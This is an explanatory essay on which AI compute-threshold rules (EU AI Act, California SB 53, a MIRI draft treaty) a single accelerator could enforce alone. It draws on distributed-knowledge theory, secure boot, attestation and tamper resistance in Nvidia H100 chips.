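# Which Compute Rules a Single AI Accelerator Can Enforce Without Outside Information

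## Accelerators, training runs and the rules written about them

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix multiplications that make up almost all the computation in modern artificial intelligence. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example in policy papers. Since 2023 lawmakers have tied legal duties to the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model, and researchers have proposed building some of the enforcement into accelerators, so that a chip stops when the work breaks a rule. But a chip can act only on facts it can establish, and a single chip may be unable to determine the size of the whole project, the purpose of the work or the country it is in. How much of a rule it can still enforce depends partly on engineering and partly on arithmetic.

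### Chips, clusters and training runs

A neural network is a long chain of matrix multiplications. The numbers in its matrices, called weights or parameters, hold what the network has learned, and the largest models have trillions of them. To multiply a matrix by a list of numbers, a processor multiplies each weight by one number from the list and adds the product to a running sum. That takes two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade-press article on the European rules, points out that writers often confuse the two, even in official documents.

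Training sets the weights. A developer feeds the network text in short fragments called tokens and has it predict each next one. Software then works out, for every weight, which small change would have improved the prediction, applies the changes and moves on to the next batch. In a language model the prediction costs about two FLOP per weight per token and the corrections about four, so a common rule of thumb puts the total at

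FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens).

A model with 10^11 weights that trains on 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model uses only a fraction of its weights on each token, only those weights count in the formula.

The whole process is called a training run. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it as a workload, often spread over many chips, that uses large quantities of data to train a model to perform some task. A treaty needs a tighter definition. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. They count any computation that optimises a model's parameters,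 including both pre-training, the first stage on very large and general datasets, and post-training, which covers all later adjustment.

One chip cannot train a large model alone. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone takes 25 chips. Developers split the model and the data over many accelerators, which then have to exchange intermediate results at very high speed. The links that carry this traffic, within and between servers, are called the interconnect, and a group of accelerators linked for joint work is called a cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes fast communication between accelerators as a key requirement for state-of-the-art training, and gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale at which frontier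 developers work.

Each accelerator also runs firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip. A manufacturer can change the firmware after the sale but not the circuits, so many proposals for rules on chips rely on firmware, plus some extra circuitry to protect it.

Number formats complicate FLOP counts because a chip can perform more operations in the same time on less precise numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues use the raw count or its equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot lower the total by choosing a format.

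### The thresholds

A training threshold is a quantity of FLOP above which a legal duty or a ban takes effect. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and its provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). An amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for the largest general-purpose models (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The 10^25 threshold still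 stands but may change, since Article 51(3) of the Act allows updates, and Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It counts integer as well as floating-point operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The count also includes later fine-tuning and modification, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, so a model's total can keep growing after its first training run. A developer above the threshold must publish transparency reports and notify the state of safety incidents; one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish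 a safety framework. The law does not ban any training run, whatever its size. California was still working on implementation in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a joint report for the Carnegie Endowment, examined the choices the state faces. A Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

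The United States also had a federal threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Researchers still cite it as a precedent because it put a compute threshold into a working reporting system, though Ansari points out that nobody tested the accuracy of the reports against a developer with reason to cheat.

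The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes much further, and no government has adopted it. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP. It would also require any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, with its chips listed on an international register. The thresholds are deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agreement would have banned the run.

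| Rule | Line | What follows above it | Standing in November 2026 | H100 chip-years at full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Risk assessment, mitigation, incident reports | In force | 320 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports | In force | 3,200 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Report to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 | 3,200 |
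| Scher and colleagues, monitored runs | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Proposal | 0.32 |
| Scher and colleagues, post-training | 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Proposal | 3.2 |
| Scher and colleagues, all training | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Proposal | 32 |
| Scher and colleagues, clusters | 16 H100-equivalents | Declared facility, registration | Proposal | none (a size, not a quantity of work) |

The people writing these rules use FLOP as a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but no one can confidently predict those before training, whereas a developer can count operations in advance. The proxy becomes less reliable as methods improve, because a model trained on 10^24 FLOP this year is more capable than one trained on the same amount two years ago. This is a serious objection to where the threshold is set, but it has little bearing on whether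 a chip could enforce a given threshold.

### The chip-year

The last column of the table rests on one conversion. An H100 at 16-bit precision does 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one chip at full use for one year performs

9.89 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

One chip performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 3,200 chip-years, which could be 3,200 chips for a year or 100,000 chips for twelve days. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 3,200 of them would cost roughly $100 million. The Austrian regulator RTR estimates that training Meta's Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 1,200 chip-years.

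Real training runs use less than a chip's full speed. Scher and colleagues treat 50 per cent use as realistic but optimistic, and at that rate 10^26 FLOP takes 6,400 chip-years. Eight-bit arithmetic about doubles the speed, which offsets the halved use. They estimate that 16 H100s working in 8-bit numbers at half use would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, and calculating from the chip-year gives the same answers. Newer accelerators are faster than the H100 but can still be measured in H100-equivalents. A chip with four times the speed counts as four H100-equivalents and needs a quarter of the time.

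A single H100 running at full use without interruption for five years, a generous working life, would perform about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a six-hundredth of California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A rule that only barred each chip from exceeding that threshold on its own would therefore have no effect.

### Why put the rule in the chip

All the laws above regulate developers and rely on what they disclose. Ansari compared the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical means of checking a reported compute figure. The obvious remedy is to collect more information, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would require a lot of it. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would hand over all the training code and give inspectors supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve the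 run in writing. States would file the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of every chip in a covered cluster, update the list at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

Milder schemes expose less information, but still a good deal. Cloud companies already record which accelerators a customer rents, for how many hours, in what network layout and with what power draw. Customer checks like those banks perform would add the owners behind a company, its key staff and its stated purpose. A rival could use these records to learn when a firm has started a big training run and how big it is. O'Gara and colleagues also worry that governments could use such mechanisms to widen surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

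Another motive besides privacy is to prevent violations, because a fine comes only after the harm and is no use if the harm is a catastrophe. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, opens with this argument. It proposes a secure processor beside each accelerator that checks work before it runs. The first rule it lists that such a device could enforce is a limit on the total FLOP of a training run. On privacy, it claims that because the checks happen locally, they would serve regulators while "removing the need for any centralised 'chip registries', geolocation capabilities or even human inspections".

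If the claim holds, a government could cap frontier training without knowing who owns which chips, where they are or what they compute. Seven months earlier, CNAS had taken nearly the opposite view, writing that on-chip mechanisms would need a way to track who owns data-centre chips and some form of inspection against tampering. The memo itself also gives reasons for caution. Its design relies on messages from other chips and periodic updates from outside, and a footnote leaves the security of the assembly chain, including the inspection of chip factories, out of scope. The memo forecast prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still placed on-chip metering of compute, including flexHEG designs, among ideas that lack a working prototype. This delay does not refute the claim. But even if the hardware worked perfectly and nobody could tamper with it, the claim would still depend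 on whether a chip can determine on its own the facts that a rule refers to.

### Measuring, enforcing, attesting and reporting

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing different things a chip might do, including measuring its activity and enforcing a rule. A chip measures when it records its own activity. H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, link traffic, memory accesses and power, but Nvidia built them for debugging, not to withstand an owner who wants a false reading. A chip enforces a rule when it slows down, stops or does not start because some condition is not met. The CNAS design, for example, includes a security module that would block a chip whose firmware or operating licence is out of date.

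A chip might attest, which means signing a statement about its identity and firmware that someone else can check. Google uses attestation to confirm that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. Attestation does not stop any computation, and it does not have to disclose much. In the scheme CNAS prefers, a user could prove how much computation a run took without revealing the code or the data. A chip might also report, which means sending its readings to an outside party, for example in a usage log.

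Ansari sorts the mechanisms differently, into monitoring, verification and enforcement, which suits a regulator who is choosing tools. For the memo's claim, it is more useful to split monitoring into measuring and reporting, because a chip with no outside connection can measure but cannot report. Reporting is also the function that raises the privacy problem. In its pure form, the claim therefore requires measurement and enforcement to be enough on their own. Attestation is available only when something else can read the signature, such as a regulator's server or another chip connected by cable.

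## What it means for a chip to know something on its own

An accelerator that enforces a rule has to decide whether to run or stop using only what is present on the chip at that moment. If an owner who follows the rule and one who breaks it leave exactly the same traces there, the chip will treat them alike. Any compute rule can be tested this way before anyone has designed a circuit or estimated a price.

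### The two-situations test

The test assumes that a chip's decision depends only on its state, its keys and its inputs. The state is the contents of its memory and counters, the keys are those the manufacturer stored in it, and the inputs are all the data and signals that reach it from outside. Other hardware in the building, the owner's plans and the law of the country can affect the decision only by changing the state or the inputs.

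It follows that if two situations give the chip the same state, keys and inputs, the chip acts the same way in both.

Now suppose a rule permits the work in one of these situations and forbids it in the other. If the chip runs in both, it does work the rule forbids, which is a false permission. If it stops in both, it refuses work the rule permits, which is a false refusal. The chip makes at least one of these errors whatever its firmware, so it cannot enforce the rule exactly.

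One such pair of situations is enough to show that a chip cannot enforce a rule. Showing that it can takes more work, because one has to exclude every possible pair. The test assumes that the firmware runs as written, that nobody has opened the chip, and that the chip can carry out any calculation on the data it holds, however long. A rule may therefore pass the test and still be impractical to enforce. A rule that fails needs a new input or new wording, because faster or better-protected circuits would not change the result.

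### A million operations and a second chip

One toy rule, the counting rule, requires a chip to stop permanently after a million operations. Another, the second-chip rule, requires a chip to stop if its owner has another chip.

The counting rule passes the test, although it is too strict to be practical, since an H100 would reach the limit of a million operations in about a billionth of a second. The chip needs a counter that adds one for every operation and keeps its value when the power goes off. Twenty binary digits are enough to count to a million. With this counter, a chip that has done its million operations always has a different internal state from one that has done fewer. If the counter went back to zero at every restart, a restarted chip that had used up its million would have the same internal state as a new one, and the rule would fail.

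For the second-chip rule, suppose an owner has a single chip in an office. In a second case, the office, owner and work are the same, but the owner also has a chip in a locked room across the street that never exchanges data with the office. The office chip has the same memory contents, keys and inputs in both cases. If it runs, that is a false permission when the owner has two chips, and if it stops, that is a false refusal when the owner has one.

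Having the chip decide at random doesn't reduce the total error. If the chip runs with probability *p*, it wrongly runs for the two-chip owner with probability *p* and wrongly stops for the one-chip owner with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

### The theory behind the test

Computer scientists worked out this reasoning in the 1980s for distributed systems, in which separate machines cooperate by exchanging messages. The task concerns the whole network, but each machine can act only on the information it holds. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990; first presented in 1984) defines what it means for such a machine to know a fact. Two situations are indistinguishable to a machine if it has the same view in both, and the machine knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation it cannot distinguish from the actual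 one.

A device can know something in this sense without thinking. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Yoram Moses (2016) applies the definition to the switch of a bedside lamp. When the switch is off, it knows that the lamp is dark. When it is on, it does not know that the lamp is lit unless the bulb can never burn out and the cord can never fail. So what a device knows depends partly on which situations are possible. If a manufacturer sold exactly one chip to each customer and could prevent all resale, even the second-chip rule would pass the test, although the manufacturer would then be enforcing the rule through its control of sales.

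Moses's main result, the knowledge of preconditions principle, is the general form of the two-situations test. If a condition must hold whenever a machine takes an action, the machine must know, whenever it acts, that the condition holds. The theorem's only assumption about the machine is that its local state completely determines whether it acts. To prove it, suppose the machine acts without knowing that the condition holds. By the definition of knowledge, the condition is false in some situation the machine cannot distinguish from the present one. Its local state is the same in both situations, so it acts there too and breaks the requirement.

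His example of this drawback is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. It loses its connection to the bank and refuses Alice, who has plenty. The bank's requirement depends only on Alice's balance, but a machine that must never break it has to refuse everyone whose balance it cannot check. The bank has decided in advance to accept such false refusals.

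*How Processes Learn* (Chandy and Misra, 1985) defines a fact as local to a machine, or to a group of machines, if that machine or group can always tell whether it is true. If a fact is local to the rest of the network, a machine that does not know it at first can learn it only by receiving a message. The paper also proves that a fact local to two separate groups can never change. This result also shows that a chip cannot enforce the second-chip rule on its own. Whether the owner has another chip depends entirely on the world outside the first chip, so if the first chip could always tell as well, the answer could never change, but it does change when owners buy and sell chips.

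A second example from Moses resembles the chip problem. Each of four networked machines holds a number, and machine 1 must print the largest and nothing else. It holds 75 and receives a message that machine 2 holds 100. It still cannot print 100, because it could have received the same message if machine 3 held 150. Even collecting all four numbers is not enough if machine 1 cannot rule out a fifth machine. An accelerator that has heard from every chip it can reach has the same problem, because its owner may have another chip that it cannot reach.

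Silence can carry information, but only under strict conditions. Ben-Zvi (2011), in *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems*, studied networks whose machines share a clock and whose messages arrive within a known time. There, a machine can learn something from a message that doesn't arrive on schedule. If up to *f* machines can crash, learning a remote fact from silence also requires at least *f* + 1 machines that had received the news and then kept quiet, a group that *Silence* (2018) calls a silent choir. *Silence* proved this central theorem, and *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) restates it. An owner can unplug any number of chips, so no number *f* limits the failures, and one chip can't learn anything from another's silence.

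### Four grades of outside information

Whether a chip can enforce a rule on its own depends on what outside information "on its own" allows. The table lists four grades of such information and how each affects the second-chip rule.

| Grade | What reaches the chip after it leaves the factory | Outside party needed after the sale | What the chip can establish about a second chip |
|---|---|---|---|
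| Sealed chip | The owner's data and no trusted message | None | Nothing |
| Signed messages | Statements that an authority has signed, which the owner may deliver by hand | A signer | What the signer believed on the day of signing |
| Peer chips | Reports from other accelerators that can prove their identity | None | That a second chip exists, if the owner connects the two |
| Live contact | Answers from a server while the chip runs | A server, whenever the chip checks | What the server's records show at the last check |

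A sealed chip still carries outside information that its manufacturer put there, including its keys, its serial number and the rule itself. Halpern and Moses allow for this when they mention information inserted into processors before they join a system. But a sealed chip cannot receive corrections. If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a sealed chip with the old figure would keep applying it permanently. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) avoids this by letting the chip accept new rules approved by enough members of a set group of stakeholders, which moves the design up to the category of chips that receive signed messages.

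Chips can exchange information with one another without involving a regulator or server, though each needs a factory key so that the others can recognise it. We can treat a group of chips as a single large chip to see what it can achieve. Halpern and Moses say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know the fact. The two-situations test then applies to the group's combined state and inputs. For example, three linked chips that pool all their data still cannot rule out the existence of a fourth chip that is not connected to them.

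A chip that can contact a server can send it a fresh random number and require a signed answer containing that number, which proves that the answer is new. But Chandy and Misra show that a machine must be unsure of an outside fact while that fact is changing. For example, an owner who buys a second chip at noon has a little time before any server can react.

The flexHEG memo's privacy claim depends on there being no external party to consult. Sealed chips and peer chips meet that condition, while live contact breaks it. Signed messages break it too, since somebody has to sign them. But the offline licence, a signed message that grants one chip a limited amount of use, is a borderline case because the chip consults nobody at the moment of decision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that carries the chip's identity and an expiry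 date and can arrive on a physical drive, so the chip never needs an internet connection. In the scheme of *Resourced Authority* (2026), an authority signs licences in a slow online process, while the chip checks and meters its own use offline.

An offline licence still depends on someone outside the chip, who decided to issue it and will have to decide whether to renew it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a licence that a chip needs for any use at all is in effect a remote off-switch. It recommends such tools for reacting to conduct that is "not observable on-device", which is the information a chip lacks on its own. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies. Renewal is the sensible dividing line, because a licence that has to be renewed brings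 the regulator back in and differs from live contact only in timing. If a licence lasts for the chip's whole life and is the same for every buyer, it does no more than a factory setting.

### Ways around the test

A chip could act on probable signs instead of certain knowledge. For example, heavy traffic on its links might be evidence of a second chip. How well this works depends on how much the signs differ between the situation the rule permits and the one it forbids. Let *d* be the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of possible observations. Then the rates of false permission and false refusal add up to at least 1 − *d*.

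Suppose a pattern appears in 90 per cent of chips whose owner has a second chip and in 5 per cent of the rest. A chip that stops when it detects the pattern has a false permission rate of 10 per cent and a false refusal rate of 5 per cent, which would be useful. Once owners learn which pattern matters, those with two chips have a reason to hide it. If they hide it well enough that it appears in only 5 per cent of their chips, the false permission rate rises to 95 per cent, the two rates add up to 1 again, and the chip does no better than chance.

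The probabilistic version of the theory of knowledge has the same weakness. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) consider requirements that a condition hold with at least a given probability when the machine acts. They prove that, under a mild independence assumption, the machine's average degree of belief in the condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition holds when it acts. In their example, Alice and Bob must fire together but communicate over an unreliable link, and they succeed in 99 per cent of the cases where Alice fires. In 0.9 per cent of cases, Alice fires even though a message has told her that Bob will not.

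A rule that tolerates some error does not require certainty each time, but this holds only once any adversary's choices are fixed. If Alice decides freely whether to start, rather than by flipping a coin with known odds, then when Bob hears nothing he has no well-defined degree of belief about whether she started. An owner's choice to break a rule is free in the same way. A chip can also meet a target for average accuracy without enforcing the rule. If one owner in a hundred has a second chip, a chip that ignores the second-chip rule is still right 99 per cent of the time it runs.

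Lawmakers could instead forbid both situations and accept the false refusals, a reasonable approach that the theory supports. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) analysed mechanisms that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a policy, a class that includes most hardware enforcement. He showed that a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one, but warned that the stricter policy may ban runs that the original allows. In the extreme case, it satisfies any prohibition by banning every run.

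Whether a stricter rule is worth having depends on how much lawful work it stops. Petrie and Aarne list keeping false positives rare among their design goals. They roughly guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances and 5 per cent if regulation demands it. The stricter version of the second-chip rule stops every sealed chip from ever running. Stricter versions of other rules may stop little lawful work.

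Sensors seem to offer a more direct way for a chip to distinguish situations that would otherwise look identical. With an antenna, a chip could pick up signals from satellites or phone masts. With a power meter, it could measure the load on the server around it. But the owner controls the room the chip sits in, and so controls what reaches the sensor. If the owner can produce the same reading in both situations, the chip again can't tell them apart. CNAS calls this spoofing, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that antenna-based location may be hard to make robust. Petrie and Aarne see a similar risk inside the server, where a sophisticated owner might falsify readings that pass through several components on their way to a monitoring device. Signals that stay within the chip are harder to alter. A sensor's usefulness therefore depends on how hard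 it is for the owner to fake its reading, which differs from one rule to the next.

Signatures prevent an owner from forging messages to a chip, but the owner can still withhold messages or leave two chips unconnected so that no report passes between them. If a chip runs until it receives proof of a violation, the owner can easily keep it running by blocking that proof. A chip that stops unless it receives proof of compliance avoids this weakness, but someone has to issue that proof for any fact outside the chip.

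## Firmware integrity and physical tampering

The two-situations test assumes that a chip runs its firmware as written and that nobody has opened it. A rule on a chip is code that compares a stored number or an incoming message with a limit and stops the chip when the comparison fails. An owner who can load other firmware can leave the comparison out. The counting rule would still pass the test, but it would have no effect because the replacement firmware would never read the counter. Every other local rule therefore depends on the rule that the chip runs only approved firmware. This rule concerns the chip's own contents, so even a sealed chip can do much of the enforcement.

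### Secure boot and the version counter

Secure boot is a start-up check that blocks firmware without an approved signature. The manufacturer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Before releasing firmware, it computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the code changes, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the code, but creating a matching signature requires the private key.

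The check has to begin with code the owner cannot replace, so chip designers put the first program in read-only memory, whose contents are fixed at the factory. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the next steps on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and on the newer Blackwell chips. At power-on, a small security processor inside the chip starts from its own read-only memory, independently of the server's main processor. The server's driver then sends it the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The security processor stops the sequence if the signature is invalid. Otherwise, it starts that firmware, which then authenticates and loads the main firmware.

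The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so the chip also needs its own record of which keys to accept. Otherwise an owner could sign altered firmware with their own key and send that key along. Manufacturers usually store the record in read-only memory or in fuses, which are tiny links that the factory burns once and nobody can restore.

A firmware signature stays valid even if the manufacturer later finds a vulnerability in the signed release. Rollback protection lets the chip reject the old release anyway. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, and the hardware allows that number to increase but never decrease. If the minimum is 7, the chip accepts signed versions 7, 8 and 9 and rejects version 6. An owner who installs version 9 can still go back to version 7 or 8 until an update raises the minimum to 9, which permanently blocks both.

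Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, calls this number a ratchet and suggests raising it in the factory on new chips. Fuses are suitable for storing it because burning them is irreversible, but they are scarce. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits, which is plenty for firmware versions and, if used sparingly, enough to stop an owner from replaying a used licence.

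### What Nvidia documents about the H100

NVIDIA's (2022) product brief for the H100 card lists secure boot as supported, using a component it calls the CEC. The brief for a related card, the H100 NVL, which Petrie quotes, also lists rollback protection and key revocation, which lets the chip reject signing keys that NVIDIA has withdrawn. Petrie infers that the H100 must contain storage that keeps its value without power and that an owner cannot easily rewrite, since rollback protection would not work without it.

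The CEC is a separate chip on the board. According to an anonymous reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, the CEC starts first and checks the firmware of the security processor inside the H100, which then checks it again using its own read-only program. The CEC also controls the memory that holds the firmware, and therefore its updates. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, presents this design as the result of four generations of work. The V100 authenticated its firmware, the T4 also encrypted it, the Ampere generation added the external chip to catch revoked firmware, and Hopper added features for confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data hidden from whoever runs the server.

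A card can have some of these protections without the others. When the CEC was in short supply, Nvidia offered Ampere cards without it. According to Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, those cards kept secure boot and rollback protection, which rely on the main chip, but lacked attestation and key revocation. Two cards with the same main chip can therefore have different means of enforcing a rule.

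It is harder to tell how strictly Nvidia uses the version counter. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of one Hopper server system that downgrading from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". That could mean that the hardware blocks the older version, or only that Nvidia won't help a customer who installs it.

Secure boot checks the firmware only at start-up. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that the hardware prevents changes to the firmware between loading and the next reset. They conclude that the chip "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". The white paper is NVIDIA's description of its own product, and its security claims don't cover some of the attacks that a determined owner would try.

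### What a successful check establishes

A successful check establishes that the code was signed with an approved key and that its version number is at least the stored minimum. It does not establish the other facts that a regulator would like to include under "genuine firmware".

Validly signed firmware can still have flaws. If version 9 contains a bug that lets an ordinary program reset the operation counter, its signature is as valid as the signature on a perfect release. The chip holds the whole program and could in principle examine it, so missing information is not the obstacle. But no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it misbehaves, and a chip that merely checks signatures does not try. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a single bad release indefinitely on any chip whose rollback counter still permits it.

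The chip also cannot detect whether a newer firmware version exists. If Nvidia publishes version 10, the chip has no information about the release until somebody sends it the update.

A chip cannot detect on its own that a signing key has leaked. A thief with the private key can produce signatures as valid as the manufacturer's own, and an employee can slip a back door into a validly signed official release, a risk Petrie also raises. Revoking the key helps only after someone has noticed the leak and the chip has received the revocation message. This works well for an owner who fears outsiders, but an owner who wants to use the stolen key has reason to block the message.

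### Attestation needs a recipient

Secure boot and attestation both begin with a hash of the firmware. Secure boot uses the hash to determine whether the chip starts, while attestation puts it in a signed report and leaves the decision to whoever reads it.

Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, describes how the H100 reports its firmware. The factory burns a unique private key into the chip's fuses, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip hashes its firmware each time it starts and signs the hash on request. A recipient who trusts Nvidia's certificate can confirm that a real H100 signed the hash and compare that hash with those of approved releases.

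In Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, the report goes to software acting for the customer who rents the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a sequence in which the customer's programs run only after the chip has passed this check, so the customer need not trust the data centre's operator. Under a compute rule, the report is supposed to catch the chip's owner. Sending it to the owner's software achieves nothing, because the owner already knows which firmware is on the chip and can ignore a bad result.

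The report therefore has to go to a regulator or to another chip that won't work with chips running unapproved firmware. Petrie wants regulators to receive the value of the version counter as well, because an owner could otherwise claim to have updated a chip that still accepts old releases. Chips that check each other need a way to recognise each other's keys. Petrie and Aarne propose storing a table of public keys in each device, and note that Nvidia already offers such a table for checks without an internet connection. Proposals to locate chips also use signed replies, with a server timing how long they take. Reports signed by a sealed chip that works alone have no effect on whether anyone obeys the rule.

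### The owner as attacker

Hardware security has mostly protected a device's user from other people. A rule on a chip must instead hold against the chip's owner, who may be the attacker and can work on the chip in private for years. Cloud companies rely on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that isolate a program and its data from the rest of the machine. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the physical security of these areas is not meant to withstand an untrusted operator whom nobody inspects. Similarly, Nvidia's threat model, as described by Nertney and Mandakolathur, covers software attacks, attempts to restore old software and "basic physical attacks" such as eavesdropping on the connections between components, but excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

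Physical attacks fall into a few kinds, with different consequences:

- An attacker can disturb a chip's operating conditions so that a check gives the wrong answer. If it is the signature check, the chip starts firmware that nobody approved.
- An attacker can extract a secret by probing the chip or by measuring side effects such as its power use. With the chip's private key, another device can impersonate it and sign false reports.
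- An attacker can alter the circuits, so that a counter stops counting or the order to halt never arrives.
- An attacker can leave the chip intact and change what surrounds it, by feeding it false signals or by moving its parts to another board.

Petrie and Aarne say the most common attack on secure boot is to disrupt the signature check. Designers often defend against this by repeating important steps and comparing the results. NVIDIA lists such countermeasures among the features it added in the generations before Hopper. Tampering by moving components around already happens commercially. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. They suggest pairing components so that each works only with its partner.

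Little research on accelerators has been published, partly because manufacturers keep their designs secret. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together the threat model and the chain of trusted components from scattered sources and experiments, and filled the remaining gaps with "well-reasoned speculations". The researchers also examined possible weak points along the system's data paths and reported their findings to Nvidia. Related work appeared in 2026. Outsiders can't easily vouch for a protection that they must reconstruct before they can test it. Processors have been studied for longer, and the results are not encouraging. Petrie and Aarne report that researchers sometimes find significant flaws in trusted execution environments that an attacker can exploit without opening the hardware.

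It isn't clear whether tampering with chips will get easier over time. O'Gara and colleagues observe that electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which can image and modify finished chips, are getting cheaper, and that machine learning has defeated some established defences against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as a chip's power use. Attackers can also use the good diagnostic tools that semiconductor factories need for faulty chips. But smaller features and more layers of wiring make the relevant circuit harder to find.

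For a rule about frontier training, the cost per chip of an attack matters more than whether the attack is possible. A year-long run at California's threshold needs about $100 million worth of H100s. If defeating the protection cost a tenth of each chip's price, that would add $10 million, which a developer working at that scale could probably afford. Petrie expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to apply reliably to thousands of chips. That is plausible, but it does not cover an attack that reveals a shared secret, such as the firmware signing key, because the secret would work on every chip at no further cost.

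One response is to spread the protection across the chip. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and able to shut off essential logic. Together they would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface. A single security processor in a protective enclosure is easier to harden, but one successful attack on it defeats the protection.

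### Seals and self-destruct mechanisms

O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-evident if it lets an inspector notice tampering quickly and cheaply but does not prevent it. A tamper-responsive device reacts by itself, for example by deleting its keys when someone opens the enclosure.

A tamper-evident enclosure can be as simple as a numbered seal. Petrie and Aarne think it could be faster to build than a tamper-responsive one, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They also think the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring would be fairly easy to adapt. Some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could open a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection. Their argument assumes that someone inspects the seals or watches the cameras. Breaking a seal doesn't change the chip's state,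 keys or inputs, so the chip behaves as it did before, and the owner faces no consequences if no one checks.

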